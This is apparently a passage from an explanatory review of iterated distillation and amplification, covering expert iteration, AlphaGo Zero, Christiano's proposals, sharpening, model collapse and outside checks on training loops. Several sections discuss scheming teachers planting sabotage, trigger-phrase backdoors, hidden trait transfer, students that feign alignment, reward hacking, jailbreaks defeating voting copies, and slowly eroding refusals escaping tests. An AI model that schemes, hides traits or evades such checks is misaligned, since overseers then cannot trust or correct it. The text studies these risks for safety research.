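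Greenblatt considers such techniques mildly to moderately promising. Some bad examples could be too subtle to detect, particularly if a scheming teacher plants them. The exact pattern of the teacher's outputs could also lead the student to develop an internal structure similar to the teacher's, even if no single example is bad. And if training any highly capable model tends to produce scheming, choosing better examples won't prevent it.

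Even a failed attempt could give some warning. If hidden sabotage in the examples corrupts the student, there may be a period when the student understands the sabotage but isn't yet inclined to lie about it. A developer could question the student during that period and show people the examples it identifies.

For removing capabilities, Greenblatt points to the 2025 paper *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. "Unlearning" means training a model to lose a particular capability, which further training can often restore. The paper proposes distilling the model after unlearning to make the removal harder to undo. The student model learns from outputs that no longer display the capability, and it doesn't have to inherit the original weights, which may retain traces of it.

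A trait is more likely to carry over if the student starts from nearly the same weights as the teacher, or if it trains on the teacher's full output probabilities. It is more likely to disappear if the student starts from an unrelated model and the trait shows only in situations that the developer leaves out of the data. Dang and colleagues trained one teacher to destroy things only when it saw a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit the habit. But this teacher was trained on fewer destructive examples, so its habit may have been weaker.

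By this reasoning, Greenblatt's least expensive option is also risky. A model trained by reinforcement learning shares a starting point with its base model, and hidden traits pass most easily through sampled text when models share a starting point. Starting from an unrelated or untrained model should reduce this transfer, but the developer then has to reproduce much of the pretraining, and Greenblatt is unsure how much computation that would save. The student could also lose good behavior that the examples don't show, such as refusing unusual requests.

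## Repeating the cycle of runtime improvement and training

A developer can treat the trained student as a new starting point, apply the runtime method to it and train again. If the method turns a policy $p$ into the better policy $T(p)$, each round $k$ produces

$$p_{k+1} \approx T(p_k).$$

BOND repeats this cycle with a moving anchor. Several rounds may improve a model far beyond what the runtime method could achieve with the original model, but each round also starts with the mistakes of the previous one.

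### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

The loop has worked best in board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration and used it to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The "expert" is a search program that runs 10,000 simulations before each move. The "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move without searching. Each round has three steps:

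1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions.
2. The expert searches from those positions, and a new apprentice learns to predict the result.
3. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches towards promising moves.

The positions come from the apprentice's own games, much as the answers in on-policy distillation come from the student. Training the apprentice on how often the search had tried each move, rather than on the chosen move alone, made it 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57% of games against the other version. Both versions predicted the expert's choice about equally well.

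After training, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search program it had imitated. When the apprentice guided the search, the program won 97% of games against the unguided version. Guidance made each search take twice as long, but doubling the number of simulations without guidance gave a win rate of only 56%. Later apprentices beat experts from earlier in training. The final program, which started with only the rules, won 75.3% of games on a small board against MoHex 1.0, a former champion, with the same number of simulations.

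According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of learning depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and on how closely the next apprentice matches the expert. The loop stalls if search no longer improves on the apprentice or if training fails to capture the improvement.

DeepMind independently developed the same method for its Go program AlphaGo Zero and used about 100,000 times as much computation in training. It replaced the current player only if a new one beat the current one. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that the related program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi.

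### A person in place of the search program

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a version of the loop for tasks where, unlike in Go, nobody can write down a rule for scoring the result, such as designing good economic policy. It is called iterated distillation and amplification, or iterated amplification for short. In the amplification step, a person answers a question with the help of several copies of the model. In the distillation step, the model learns to give the same answer on its own.

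Suppose a person wants to know which of two designs for a public transit system is better. The person asks one copy of the model to compare the designs' usefulness, another to compare their cost and a third to look for risks, then weighs the answers. The model trains on the original question and the person's final answer. In the next round, each copy can do alone what previously took a person and three copies.

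If the person asks five subquestions each time and training loses nothing, then after eleven rounds the model would answer as well as a hierarchy of about 12 million copies of that person. It would answer in one pass and might use a completely different method.

The proposal is meant to avoid two problems. Training a model to maximize a reward can lead to reward hacking, while a model that only imitates a person can't do much better than that person. Here, the way the person divides questions and combines the results determines what counts as a good answer.

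The safety argument works by induction, starting from a person with good aims. If amplifying an aligned model always gives an aligned system, and distilling an aligned system always gives an aligned model, then the model stays aligned however capable it becomes. Many runtime methods would fail the first condition. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano says that using AlphaGo Zero's kind of search to achieve a simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve alignment, but that letting a model think for longer might.

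### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested on five puzzles whether the loop can learn without an external score. In one puzzle, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and must predict where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. The amplified system splits a question about 40 shuffles into two sub-questions, first where the item is after 20 shuffles, then where 20 more would move it from there.

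A hand-written program replaced the person. A second network learned to predict the program's choices, so each puzzle took only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program. Ordinary supervised training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification solved the puzzles almost as quickly as supervised training, but used about twice as much computation per question.

The student was always less accurate than its amplified teacher. On each harder level of a puzzle, the teacher was slightly less accurate than the student had been on the level below, because it needed several correct answers from the student. If the student is right 98% of the time and the teacher needs two of its answers, the teacher is right about 96% of the time. In these puzzles, the losses in accuracy stayed small enough for the cycle to keep progressing to harder levels.

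The experiments show that such a loop can be stable, but not that people can divide real problems in this way. Puzzles about shuffles and graphs also can't test whether a model keeps good aims. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei wrote that later versions would probably include feedback from actual people.

### How errors build up

The induction requires each step to preserve alignment perfectly, but no training method does. If each round of distillation spoils the model's behavior in 1% of the situations it previously handled well, the model still behaves well in $0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$ of situations after ten rounds, and in 37% after 100 rounds.

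Amplification might also repair some failures, for instance when one copy notices another's mistake. If it repairs a fraction $r$ of the existing failures in each round, and distillation then spoils a fraction $\ell$ of the good behavior, the failure rate settles at

$$f^* = \frac{\ell}{r + \ell(1-r)}.$$

With $\ell = 1\%$, the failure rates are:

| Failures repaired in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
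|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Even modest repair stops the failures from growing indefinitely, but amplification can also multiply them. If each answer depends on five calls to the model and one bad reply ruins the result, a failure rate of 1% becomes 4.9% after one round, 22% after two and 72% after three, even if distillation adds no errors.

### Reliability and security amplification

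Christiano addresses this problem with another runtime step, called reliability amplification. Three copies of the model discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals are acceptable. If each copy fails independently 1% of the time, two or more fail at once 0.03% of the time. In the best case, where two sound copies always outvote a bad one, voting before each of the five calls more than offsets the multiplied risk of failure, as long as the initial failure rate is below about 7%.

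Real copies may not reach this best case. Two good copies may propose different good plans and fail to agree on either. If the bad copy is much more capable than the others, it may persuade them. The copies also share weights, so they tend to fail on the same questions. Even if their failures were independent, a jailbreak that works on each copy 99% of the time would work on at least two of the three 99.97% of the time, so voting would make the model slightly worse.

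Security amplification makes the inputs that cause a model to misbehave harder to find. Christiano's main idea was to divide the input so that no single copy of the model reads all of it. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it reads a certain phrase. A separate copy could handle each word, while another works out the meaning of the sentence by asking questions about its parts. An attacker who sends the phrase would then fail, and would have to get the copies to assemble it.

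Christiano later accepted that this technique can't work alone. Even if it did, it would remove only the weaknesses that came from the person or the earlier model, and distillation can add new ones in every round.

### Good imitation with different aims

The other main objection is that aligned parts don't necessarily make an aligned whole. Thousands of well-meaning clerks, each handling one slip of paper, could together carry out a harmful plan that none of them understands. Christiano answers that harmful aims come from particular pressures in a system, so the task is to combine the copies without adding such pressures. Whether people can solve hard problems by dividing them this way is an open question.

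Distillation has a similar weakness, because training compares only what the student and teacher write. A student that shares the teacher's aims and one that has learned to produce whatever the trainer expects can give identical answers to every training question. The KL divergence between student and teacher is zero in both cases, yet the two students may act differently when they have an opportunity that training never offered. Through subliminal learning, a trait that enters in one round could also pass to the next through unrelated text.

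*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the amplified system also oversees the student during training. Christiano hoped that the overseer could inspect the student's internal reasoning as well as its answers, and search for inputs that make the student fail. In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one commenter says the hardest part of the approach is making distillation safe.

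Oversight of this kind requires a stronger definition of alignment than good behavior. A weak model may behave well only because it can't do much harm, so its behavior is weak evidence about its more capable successor. Each model has to behave well and also judge its successor correctly, including the successor's ability to judge the next one.

### Sharpening

In most of these loops, a language model generates answers, scores them itself and trains on the best, with no person involved. This often improves performance, even though it can't create information the model doesn't already have. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the improvement as "sharpening". Models are often better at judging an answer than at producing a good one, so training can shift probability towards answers the model already rates highly.

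In their simplest version, the score is the log-probability the model gives to the whole answer. They first used it to choose the best of 50 samples, which often beat the usual shortcut of taking the most likely token at each step, across seven models and a range of tasks. Training on the chosen answers then kept some of the improvement. They note that best-of-N suits this kind of training because its samples are independent, unlike the steps in a chain of thought.

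Like any form of best-of-N, the method rarely finds an answer that the model almost never gives. Huang and colleagues measure this limit by the average of $1/p(y^* \mid x)$ over prompts, where $y^*$ is the answer that the original model scores highest. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores answers needs more samples as this average grows. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can sometimes do better.

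Their reinforcement learning version also shows what repetition does. With this score and one particular setting of the KL penalty, the ideal student squares the probability of each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model has three possible answers to each question, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The most likely one is correct on 60% of questions, and the second on the other 40%. Repeating the process gives:

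| Rounds | Correct with one attempt | At least one of 16 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 49% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 56% | 94% |
| 3 | 60% | 69% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% |

Single-attempt accuracy rises quickly, then stops at 60%, the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer was correct at the start. On the other questions, training removes the correct answer. Most of these rounds may also be unnecessary. Huang and colleagues prove that once an answer has a probability above 50%, choosing the most likely token at each step always produces it. In the example, this method reaches 60% accuracy after one round, with little loss of variety.

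### What happens in practice

Self-distillation experiments show the same trade-off. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) cites a test on Qwen3-8B in which the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the share solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), the teacher receives a correct answer sampled from the model. The trained students had good average accuracy but often gained little from extra attempts.

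*SPECTRUM* (2026) followed a coding model through five rounds of training on its own unselected programs. First-attempt accuracy rose, but the variety of correct programs among 64 samples fell to 66.4% of its original level. The paper's own method kept 89.9% of the original variety and solved 2.2 percentage points more problems within 64 attempts.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) explains why the loss of variety can compound. In self-distillation the teacher is a version of the student, so it loses variety when the student does. The choice of training objective can offset this, but reverse KL made variety collapse and damaged performance.

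Loss of variety also makes the next round less useful. Best-of-16 sampling gives no improvement if all 16 samples are the same. A loop can therefore level off because its samples have become too similar, even if better answers exist.

Broader research on "model collapse" examines models trained repeatedly on their own text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that common patterns take over while rare and complex ones fade, and that these effects can appear after only a few rounds. Rare bad answers won't necessarily fade as well. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that write many tokens in parallel, and finds that repeated training on their own samples can make some rare events more common and shorten answers.

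Two remedies have some support. According to work cited in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, adding the generated text to the original data limits the damage, whereas replacing the original data allows collapse. A developer can also divide the generated data among several models. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), a single small model predicted text best for the first two or three rounds, but a group of four did best over ten rounds.

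These experiments tested models on mathematics, coding, science questions and text prediction, so it is unknown how quickly refusals of unusual requests would fade. *One Symptom, Three Levers* does describe a loss relevant to safety. A teacher that has seen the solution expresses less doubt, and a student that copies its confidence can do much worse on unfamiliar problems.

### Checks from outside the loop

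Board games provide a check that a language model scoring its own outputs lacks. The rules of Go determine the winner of every game, even a badly played one, regardless of how the program rates its own moves. The puzzles in the 2018 experiments had a less obvious check, because the amplified system received the true answer to each basic question it generated, such as where one shuffle moves an item. Every chain of subquestions could therefore end in a fact that the model hadn't supplied.

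Code that has to pass tests and mathematics that a proof checker can verify offer something similar, but the check has to come early. In the sharpening example, a perfect checker with 16 samples could at first find a correct answer to almost every question. After three rounds of self-scoring, it could do so for only 69% of questions, because the model had almost stopped producing correct answers to the rest.

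No comparable test exists for whether an answer is honest or appropriately cautious. A developer can instead have people read samples, use a critic with different training, or attack the model with prompts not used in the loop. If the developer trains on the failures these checks find, or keeps choosing the version that scores best on them, the checks become part of the loop and the developer needs new ones.

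The developer's choice of comparison model also affects whether tests detect a gradual decline. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and this rate falls by one percentage point per round. With 500 test requests, chance alone typically moves each score by about a point, so a comparison with the previous round would probably miss every decline. A comparison with the original model after ten rounds would show a drop of ten points.
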